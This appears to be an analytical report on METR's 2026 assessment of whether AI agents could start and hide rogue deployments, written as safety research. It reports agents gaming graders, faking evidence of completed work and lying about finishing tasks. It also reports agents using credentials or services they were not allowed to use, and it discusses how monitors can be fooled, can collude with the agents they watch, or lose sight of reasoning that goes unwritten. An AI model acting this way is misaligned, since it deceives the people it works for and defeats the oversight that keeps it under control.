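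Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the use of logarithms. They found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as human time rises from 2 minutes to 30, and then get steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects comparisons with old models more than comparisons among 2026 models, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes.

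### Rebuilding a program without its source code

MirrorCode is a benchmark that METR funded and developed with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. According to METR, agents can complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results in April, shortly after the period the study covered.

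The weeks of work in MirrorCode are consistent with a 12-hour horizon partly because MirrorCode shows what agents can sometimes do, whereas the horizon describes a 50% success rate across a varied set of tasks. The type of task also helps the agent. The new program must do what the original does, so any difference in their outputs for the same input means the copy has a mistake. An agent can fix thousands of these mistakes one after another without having to decide what is worth building.

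MirrorCode is good evidence that an agent could write the software for a rogue deployment, such as a program that starts more agents and passes work between them. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would know where to run that software or when to stop to avoid being noticed.

### Why cheap checking makes such a difference

METR consistently found that agents could do days or weeks of expert work in rebuilding programs, finding security flaws and making code run faster, but were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Wiblin (2026), presenting 80,000 Hours' account of the study, quotes METR's description of agents as "much weaker in domains that made hill-climbing difficult or risky". Hill-climbing means making many small attempts, learning quickly whether each one helped, and building on those that did.

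An agent is much more likely to succeed if it can check its work and try again. For example, if each attempt to fix a bug has an independent one-in-five chance of working, and a test shows immediately whether the bug has gone, the agent has a 99% chance of succeeding within twenty tries. An agent that must take thirty steps without being noticed cannot take back a step that somebody has seen. Even if it gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of getting through all thirty is only about 21%.

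Wiblin describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and an instruction to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. Feedback in business is slow and unclear, since a plan may fail because the product is bad, because nobody heard of it or because four days was too short. Many capable people would also make nothing from $5,000 in four days, so the trial would be stronger evidence with human attempts for comparison.

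A shop in San Francisco is a better example. Andon Labs, a separate organisation, put an AI in charge of it, and the AI made mistakes that a competent manager would be unlikely to make. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also mismanaged the schedule so badly that the shop had to close for three days. Each decision might have looked reasonable on a narrow view of the task, but the AI didn't notice how its decisions fitted together, and no automatic test revealed the problem.

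Keeping a rogue deployment hidden is closer to managing an ongoing operation than to solving a single technical problem. The agent would have to understand which records its actions leave, maintain its access and avoid writing down anything incriminating. If an investigation began, separate sets of company records would all have to fit the same innocent explanation. The agent could not safely practise any of this on the real system, because a failed attempt would itself leave evidence.

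When agents tried to act covertly, METR saw them make obvious mistakes, such as giving incoherent explanations. David Rein, the METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic, also compiled 16 strategies for evading the company's monitoring that would work and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than guessing at telling the two kinds apart, so they are unlikely to devise a working strategy alone.

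But with only 32 strategies, this test could miss a modest ability. A model that was right 60% of the time would average about 19 correct answers, and guessing would produce 19 or more fairly often. The test also measures ability only if the models were trying. A model reluctant to think about evading its monitors could score as low as one that was unable to.

How long the weakness will last depends on its cause. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the result, so companies have found it easier to improve models at coding and mathematics than at choosing a research direction. Wiblin says companies badly want their models to plan strategy better, and nobody yet knows whether more of the current training will achieve this.

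Older evidence from Kwa and colleagues suggests steady improvement. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. If stealth and strategy follow the same pattern, companies can't rely on agents staying weak at them. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, which makes them a poor stand-in for outwitting an investigator.

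### When the measurements fail

Estimating an agent's time horizon requires some tasks that it fails. If an agent solved every eight-hour task, the data would show that its horizon was above eight hours but could hardly distinguish twelve hours from sixty. METR had this problem with the best public models by early 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 appeared to have doubled the previous record in two months, but with an interval that wide, the jump might have been partly due to the choice of tasks.

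METR (2026) had already tried to fix this in January by expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But according to Wiblin, the most capable models in the risk study completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including ones that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. The study therefore had a reasonable lower bound on what those models could do in software, but almost no upper bound.

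In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people. Harder tasks of the same kind would not answer this objection, which rests partly on limits that METR had itself acknowledged. Programs score all the tasks, none involves other agents, few require the agent to economise on a scarce resource, and very few punish a mistake. A hidden rogue deployment, by contrast, would face opponents, limited computing power and heavy penalties for error, and nobody would tell it how well it was doing.

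This is a strong objection to using time horizons to judge whether agents could hide, but a much weaker one to METR's finding that they could start a small rogue deployment. The tasks do cover ordinary engineering such as setting up machines and running software on them, and the companies' own use of agents also supports the finding. METR was right to use other evidence to assess strategy and stealth, though those observations are fewer and less systematic.

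#### A model that cheated too much to measure

Evaluators also have to decide how to score reward hacking, in which agents sometimes cheat because training has rewarded them for appearing to succeed. Suppose ten of the invented agent's failures, five on the four-hour tasks and five on the eight-hour ones, were cheats that had fooled the scoring program. Counting them as successes would raise the agent's horizon from two hours to about eight.

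In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same set-up. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that counting the cheating runs as successes raised the figure to over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

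Leaving those runs out removed much of the evidence from the longest tasks. R&D World gives the result without them as 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting a run as a failure when the model cheats can make the model look weaker than it is, because it might have been able to finish the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it never did. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is clearly better for a company that wants useful software. But it may understate the danger in a study of rogue deployments, because finding a way round a restriction is closer to what a rogue agent would need to do than finishing the task honestly. Evaluators could report both how well each model did honest work and how often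 it got round the rules undetected.

### What METR found in November 2026

By the autumn, METR was putting more weight on tasks that require judgement. In September, it had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where timing the training run shows whether an idea has worked. Another was to assess conceptual arguments, which have no such objective test.

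*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's new capability update on public models. It adds tasks far longer than those in the old set, as well as open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs by whether METR could use them. In another, models rated philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

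The length of checkable tasks that AI models can complete has continued to grow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The new lengths are less certain than the old ones because METR mostly estimated the human times instead of measuring them. Paying experts to spend a week or more on each task, several times over, would be slow and expensive.

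The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they were worse than people at rating the philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal adds that Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two reports do not fit together perfectly, but the most likely explanation is that the best designs were close to useful and METR still did not want to adopt any of them.

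Agents also improved at real work, though from a low base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March, the month METR's window closed, and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

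These success rates are far below what one would expect from METR's time horizons for tasks of the same length. The investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal reports, used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time. He got nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, and he thinks the gap has roughly tripled since June.

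Agents' judgement had improved somewhat since early 2026, though the gap between their checkable and uncheckable work may have grown because the checkable work improved so fast. For a company worried about rogue deployments, agents' absolute level of ability matters more than this gap, because an agent doesn't become easier to catch when its coding improves faster than its planning.

The two judgement tasks that the press described test whether a model has good taste in research. Neither requires it to hide anything or predict what an opponent will do next, so neither shows whether agents have become stealthier. A model that gets better at judging research plans might also get better at judging plans for evading an investigation, but the two skills could develop separately. METR could easily test this by giving the newest models Rein's 32 strategies, or a larger set of the same kind, and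 seeing whether they still do little better than guessing.

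## Judging whether the agents would try

METR counted an agent as having a motive if it might attempt harmful actions, whatever its reasons. METR could not observe those reasons directly, so it looked at what agents had done and what their training had rewarded. Its main evidence was 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It also considered the companies' own attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. It put little weight on staged demonstrations or on benchmarks of how models tend to behave. This seems sensible, because a model may treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game.

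### How METR collected and graded the incidents

Of the incidents, 24 came from public documents, 18 from METR's own tests of the companies' models, and two from companies in the study that shared them anonymously, according to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR found the public incidents by having an AI agent search documents, and kept every one that was described in enough detail. Anthropic's system cards, the documents published with a new model to describe its tests and behaviour, provided 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post provided the other three. METR believes that most of the public incidents happened during real use, and it excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

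METR graded each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope or limits the user set, for example by breaking out of a sealed-off test environment or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness is how much the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions, for example by lying to the user. An agent can do one without the other. It might openly delete files nobody asked it to touch, or stay within its task and lie about having finished.

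Both scales have four tiers, which depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. It scored overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to detect reliably.

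These scales suit METR's question because the upper tiers describe what a rogue deployment would have to do to survive. But they measure skill as well as willingness. A stronger agent would score higher than a weaker one that was equally willing to break rules, because it could do things that people find harder. A rise in the scores over time would therefore not by itself show that agents had become more inclined to misbehave. Opus 4.7 was also an odd choice of grader, since it was the agent in seven of the incidents.

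### What the agents did

One agent created a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as evidence that it had completed its task, according to Secure AI Now. Another accidentally saw the correct answer it was supposed to estimate. It used the answer but widened its confidence interval so that the result would not look "implausibly tight". An analysis of the model's internal activity found signs of concepts such as "avoiding suspicion" while it did this. The second case is more worrying because the agent made its own work worse to seem honest.

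Two other agents tried to hide what they had done. One decided that solving a very hard cryptographic puzzle would take too much effort, so it tricked the program that checked the answer. It designed the trick to erase itself afterwards, as Wiblin recounts. The other, an internal OpenAI model, ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to remove the evidence of how it had reached its result, according to Futurism.

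In the incident closest to a rogue deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had been given, but the account had run out of credit. Opus acknowledged in its reasoning that the task required GPT-3.5. It then noted that the scoring program checked only the output, found a free AI model online, and used that instead. This caused no harm, but the agent had run short of a resource and got more from a source its user had not approved.

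### What a collection like this can show

According to METR, 25 of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. This rules out the explanation that agents only break rules by mistake, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions would have no reason to hide what it had done.

The collection of incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs it came from. Anthropic's 13 published incidents for Claude Mythos Preview would imply a much higher rate of misbehavior if its staff had used the model a thousand times than if they had used it ten million times. METR also chose its own 18 incidents because they seemed interesting after a quick review. It had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and there were probably more attempts that failed.

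Readers also cannot use the collection to compare companies. Anthropic appears so often mainly because it publishes detailed accounts of its models' misbehaviour. However badly a company's agents behaved, it would have contributed no public incidents if it had published nothing.

METR is somewhat reassured that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the transcripts and logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But the collection contains only incidents that somebody noticed, which weakens this evidence, because an agent that had erased its records would probably not be included. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

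### How often agents cheat

On METR's longest tasks, agents cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs, a figure that Secure AI Now also reports. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task disallowed. The true share may be higher because any cheating that METR missed would count as an honest success.

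Because this rate leaves out failed runs, it can rise as tasks get harder, even if agents become no more inclined to cheat. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in five of every 100 attempts at any task. If it also succeeds honestly 95 times at an easy task, cheating accounts for 5% of its successes. If it succeeds honestly only 25 times at a hard task, cheating accounts for 17%.

In the most striking result, Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at a single programming task once the task was hard enough, according to METR's report as Wiblin quotes it. That figure includes attempts where the cheat failed. The rate is not typical even of Opus 4.6. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the same model cheated 45% of the time on a set of impossible coding problems and 24% of the time on impossible tasks that involved operating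 a computer through its screen.

OpenAI's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from after the study period, is about 1 in 400. According to Transformer, this is the share of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees in which the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Overstating how well work went usually does not count, although OpenAI says most of the misbehaviour it sees is of this milder kind. The estimate therefore covers only serious misconduct, and the rate of cheating would be higher.

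To estimate the rate of 1 in 400, OpenAI took the opening parts of real sessions, had the new model continue them in a simulation and used a monitor to grade the final turn. An agent has many chances to misbehave in a long session, so the rate for whole sessions could be higher. The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also saw similar increases over the previous model when it monitored actual use.

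Most of the gap between 80% and 1 in 400 comes from how hard the tasks are and how serious an act must be to count. As an invented example, suppose one office task in a hundred is hard enough to make an agent cheat 80% of the time, and the agent never cheats on the others. It would then cheat on 0.8% of all tasks. If three in ten of those cheats were serious, the rate of serious misconduct would be 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. The same agent could therefore have both rates. The real figures describe different models from different companies, so they cannot confirm this explanation, but Wiblin gives much the same reason for the low rates that companies report. He also cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples.

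Even a low rate of misconduct can produce many incidents at a company with many agents. If agents committed serious misconduct in 1 in 400 tasks and handled 100,000 tasks a week, there would be about 250 serious incidents a week.

The reported rate of cheating also depends on what counts as cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) mentions an earlier audit of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. That audit counted agents that had looked up published solutions or overwritten tests. *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts and probing of the test's infrastructure, so it would report a higher rate for the same behaviour.

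Rates of misbehavior can differ widely even between two sets of ordinary coding sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce looked for severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission. It found them in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and in practically none of 3,671 sessions from its own staff. Transluce used the same kind of automated judge on both sets, so the difference probably comes from the users, their tasks or the models they chose.

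### Newer comparisons between models

By September 2026 researchers could compare many models on the same tasks. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on assignments in ten categories, including mathematics, protein design and board games. In most of them the researchers left a clue that led to something the agent should not use, such as a colleague's submission. Finding the clue did not count as cheating, but opening the forbidden material usually did. Overall scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

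One of their examples shows that an agent's stated intentions can be a poor guide to its actions. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who would assess its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent what it could do and that it should not look at that work. Its next action was to open the colleague's file.

These scores come from agents under unusual pressure, because in several categories the checker rejected all honest work. The jigsaw task, for example, asked agents to count the pieces, but the checker accepted only a planted number unrelated to the picture. Agents could not easily tell that honest work was hopeless, so this is a fair test of what they do when they keep failing. But it is weak evidence of how often they would cheat at a task that was going well, so Grok's score of 78% is not its rate of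 cheating on ordinary work.

Small changes in wording made a large difference. Phan and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to the instructions and measured the average score again:

| Agent | Original instructions | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

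Much of Astra's cheating evidently happened only because nobody had forbidden it. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to assume it could do anything its user had not clearly prohibited. Gemini's results are harder to excuse, because it still cheated most of the time after being explicitly told to stop. The software around the model also mattered. Muse Spark's cheating rate rose from 42% to 97% when the researchers replaced its developer's own agent software with a general-purpose alternative.

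Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the clues than newer models did and acted on fewer of those they found. But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no clear trend with capability. Every model AISI tested on hacking exercises tried to cheat some of the time, and AISI concluded that how a company trains a model matters a great deal. Both results could be right if newer models cheat more because of how companies trained them rather than because they are more capable.

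### From cheating to a motive for a rogue deployment

Cheating on tests is relevant to rogue deployments only if agents that cheat might also do something worse. Wiblin outlines an argument that they might: training rewards apparent success, hard tasks make shortcuts attractive, and more computing power helps an agent finish its task, so an agent may take computing power without permission.

#### Training rewards apparent success

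In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. A cheat that the scoring program misses scores as well as a real solution. Suppose a model attempts a very hard task 100 times, solves it honestly once and cheats undetected five times. Five of the six high-scoring attempts are then cheats. On an easier task with 90 honest solutions and five undetected cheats, cheats would make up only about 5% of the high-scoring attempts. Companies can therefore unintentionally teach more cheating as they train their models on harder tasks.

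Companies can't easily solve this by also rewarding honesty, because models can game that reward too. Phan and colleagues mention that Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that if monitors watch a model during training, evading them may be the most efficient way for it to earn its reward (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*).

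The best evidence for this step is an experiment at Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a version of Claude Opus to reward hack. In simulations it attacked outside companies' systems, once after describing those systems as real. The same model without that training never made an unauthorised attack. This shows that training can cause the behaviour and that cheating can spread well beyond the tasks where a model learned it. However, the researchers were trying to make the model cheat, and ordinary training may have a much weaker effect.

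Training can also reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5 cheated 49% of the time across nine of CheatBench's categories, while Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time. So the first step describes how companies have often trained their models, and they can change how they do it.

#### Hard tasks make shortcuts attractive

The high rates on hard and impossible tasks support this step, but some of them may reflect confusion. Phan and colleagues repeated another group's chess test, in which agents were told to beat the best chess programs. No agent can do this through its own play, so an agent might reasonably conclude that the test allowed some other method. Astra used a forbidden chess program in 90% of its games. When the researchers instead told Astra that they wanted to measure its ability against other players, the rate fell to 15%.

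Agents also take shortcuts they do not need. Cursor, which makes coding software, checked how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved a set of programming problems and found that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked the sources, the model's success rate fell only from 87% to 73%, so it must have been able to solve most of the problems whose fixes it had looked up. Looking up a fix is often what a user wants, so not every such run was dishonest. Difficulty makes cheating more likely, but a company could not prevent cheating just by giving agents easier work.

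#### More computing power helps finish the task

Extra computing power usually helps an agent with work it can check, because it can test more ideas in the same time or hand parts of the job to other agents. Companies also limit how much computing power an agent may use, so it will sometimes run short. But extra machines don't help an agent that lacks a password or has misunderstood the request. Even an agent that is short of computing power may not need to run more agents, and there is no rogue deployment unless it does.

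#### An agent may take it without permission

The evidence for the last step is thinner. Opus 4.6's search for a free model is one example. OpenAI describes another. When a job on a remote machine could not read its files, GPT-5.6 Sol found stored login credentials, copied them to that machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to use those credentials. In a hacking exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

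In each case an agent used something it had no permission to use because that helped with its task, but none of the agents started more agents and left them running. METR marks some of its 44 incidents as approaching the severity that a minimal rogue deployment would require, but describes none as a rogue deployment. The argument relies on inferring from similar behaviour that an agent willing to borrow credentials or use an unapproved model would sometimes also launch further agents. The inference is plausible, and METR itself uses the word "plausibly".

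This motive would also be short-lived. An agent that takes computing power to finish a task has little reason to keep it afterwards, and it would gain nothing from hidden copies that could survive a serious shutdown attempt. It might hide its activity until it had submitted its work. The argument therefore supports the small rogue deployments in METR's verdict much better than robust ones, which would need an agent with some reason to continue after the task was done.

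### A milder problem or an early form of the same one

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish or appear to finish the work. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Companies have reported similar findings. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and had never seen GPT-5.6 Sol reach that level. According to AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding sessions had found no real cases of scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it.

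On one reading, task-driven cheating is a milder problem because the agent pursues only a good result and often stops when told to, and its developer can correct the training that caused the behaviour. Secure AI Now disagrees and argues that only a gap in capability separates cheating to finish a task from undermining oversight to stay autonomous.

That goes too far, because the two also differ in what the agent is trying to achieve. Greater capability would make a cheating agent better at cheating, but it would not by itself give the agent the goal of lasting existence outside its developer's control. In Anthropic's experiment, the model that had learned to reward hack did far more serious things than cheat on a test, but in at least one of the simulations its goal was still only to get the answer key.

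The same experiment also shows that a limited aim does not limit the damage an agent can do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* argues that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage", since a broad goal and access to the real world are enough. METR found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 spent days trying to trick a scoring program. The dispute therefore hardly matters for the narrow claim that agents might start small rogue deployments, because an agent trying only to finish its work could have sufficient reason to start one. It matters much more for how long agents would try to keep one going.

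The absence of observed power-seeking offers some reassurance, because the agents of early 2026 were poor at hiding things and companies caught a great deal of clumsy misbehaviour. Companies could still have missed it, since an agent that wanted lasting power would have good reason to hide it. METR argued that a company that detected so much overt cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have detected worse tendencies too. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

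This makes improvement hard to interpret. Opus 5.5's low score on CheatBench could mean that Anthropic has trained a more honest model or that the model has become better at recognising traps. Phan and colleagues checked whether agents behave better when they suspect a test. Agents that voiced such a suspicion cheated more often, in 75% of runs compared with 62% for the rest. But an agent that had learned to hide its suspicions would be counted in the second group.

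After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed a more direct test. It wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour back to the training runs that reinforced it and establish whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, The Decoder reports. Investigators could also remove the suspect training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. If a model stopped cheating but still took resources it did not need for any task, the theory that agents misbehave because training rewarded apparent success would be wrong or incomplete.

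## Judging whether safeguards would stop them

To stop an agent that is able and willing to start a rogue deployment, a company can limit the agent's permissions, require a second person to approve sensitive requests, run monitors, and have staff act on what the monitors flag. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. It found it more reassuring that the most advanced models could not do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, so anyone who read the reasoning was likely to see a plan.

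### Permissions and approvals

According to Secure AI Now, agents often had permissions like an employee's, and METR knew of no company that strictly required humans to oversee what agents did. Convenience explains much of this. 80,000 Hours reports that most people who use agents at technology companies let them act without asking first, because an agent that keeps stopping for approval gets less done. AI companies may be more careful, but unless they are much stricter, some of their agents can do whatever their research scientists can. Such an agent would not have to break into anything to start a small rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power it might use unnoticed is roughly enough to run one copy of an existing leading model.

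Copying the weights of the newest model is harder, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, where 80,000 Hours reports that a second person must approve access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but 80,000 Hours could not tell as of May 2026 whether the company had introduced it. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta. METR's own summaries do not mention approvals.

A second approver helps only if that person reads the request, and would help much less if a busy employee handed the job to another agent. The rule protects mainly against an agent taking the weights and running them without any safeguards, a worse outcome than the small rogue deployments METR considered plausible.

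### Monitors and the people who answer them

Companies mostly monitor their models with their own models, because getting permission to use a competitor's is inconvenient. A model may therefore have to report on a copy of itself, and METR warned that monitors and agents might collude. A company can test for this by showing the monitor invented examples of misbehaviour and checking whether it flags them. According to 80,000 Hours, companies mostly do not think collusion is a problem yet and are not running such tests at scale. A monitor that could tell invented examples from real ones might also pass the test by flagging only the invented ones.

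A company can reduce the risk of collusion by using an older, weaker model as the monitor, but a weaker monitor may miss more. In METR's experiments, summarised in its autumn 2025 progress report, models with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors. But METR also trained a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, which is perhaps 25 times larger, and the small model learned to fool it.

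Anthropic uses weaker models to monitor stronger ones, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which draws on the company's August risk report. These monitors read transcripts after the work is done, so they can expose misbehaviour but not block it. Anthropic says they cover most high-risk internal use, without giving a percentage. For some of the rest, it reads only 0.2% of transcripts.

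Someone then has to investigate the flags. In September 2026, OpenAI simulated how its new model GPT-6 Astra would handle 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of them and serious misbehaviour in 0.063%. At a company whose agents handle 100,000 tasks a week, those rates would produce about 13,600 minor flags and 63 serious ones each week. A security team could investigate 63 cases but not 13,600, so a monitor helps little if it flags a rogue deployment as minor. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, Astra sometimes avoided the top rating, which alerts the security team immediately.

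The speed of the human response varies widely. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI reported at the end of October that, outside OpenAI's most advanced training runs, alerts reached people only in office hours, and that OpenAI had switched them off for internal use of its coding agent, Codex. An agent is most likely to hold an employee's permissions when it is used internally. Diario TI also describes human review at Anthropic as slow.

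### Why written reasoning mattered so much

A language model produces text in small pieces, and in the usual design it performs a fixed number of calculations in sequence for each piece. If a problem needs a longer sequence, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. METR learned from the companies that the most capable model at each of them could not do long serial reasoning without a written chain of thought. METR called this evidence crucial. It meant that an agent would have had to work out a long and difficult deception in writing.

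METR also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without reasoning, ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, and asked the companies what they had observed. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A model rewarded for clear, harmless-looking reasoning could learn to write it whatever it was doing. The information about design is stronger evidence than the companies' statement because it concerns what a model can do at all. The statement depends on the companies' word and doesn't rule out that they trained the reasoning this way by accident.

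In METR's earlier experiments, models had to solve a PhD-level problem in one science while convincing a monitor that they were working on a problem in another. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were highly effective when the model needed to reason to solve the problem. In a related experiment, they were also better at detecting hidden work that required a lot of reasoning or that the model often got wrong.

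So reading an agent's reasoning works best against plans the agent finds difficult. Surviving an investigation would be difficult, but starting a small rogue deployment might not be. Shlegeris estimates that it would take twenty lines of code, which an agent could perhaps write with very little reasoning for a monitor to read. The evidence therefore gives much stronger support to METR's claim that rogue deployments would not have been robust than to a claim that none would start.

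In the exercise at Anthropic, METR's researcher defeated existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought monitors would probably catch a current model that tried to defeat them, because they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read his notes. This will hold only while models need the equivalent of those notes and remain poor at stealth.

#### What would undo it

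*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model's chain of thought. The model must write out its reasoning and need to do so. The text must be in language people can read, and it must match what the model computed. A monitor must be able to spot harmful behaviour in the text, and must do better with it than with the agent's actions alone. A new design that lets a model reason internally would break the first condition, on which the other four depend.

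Companies can also make a model's reasoning less reliable for monitoring by training on it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent. In June 2026 METR credited OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol this way.

Despite that restraint, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol did, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. It can also do far more without written reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

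Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models problems to solve along with instructions for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Sol had managed this in only 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. This control increased during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning. Apparently, a company can avoid that known mistake and still lose readable reasoning.

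Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that it has a "looped" structure, which would let it do more reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this leaves open whether they explain how much it can do without written reasoning. An outside assessor would have to revisit the question that METR found crucial in the spring. This could be awkward at Anthropic, whose October agreement with METR puts details of model architecture off limits.

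The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, although the reasoning remained legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released Astra despite the scrutiny its disclosure attracted, so bad publicity alone may not make companies keep their models' reasoning readable.

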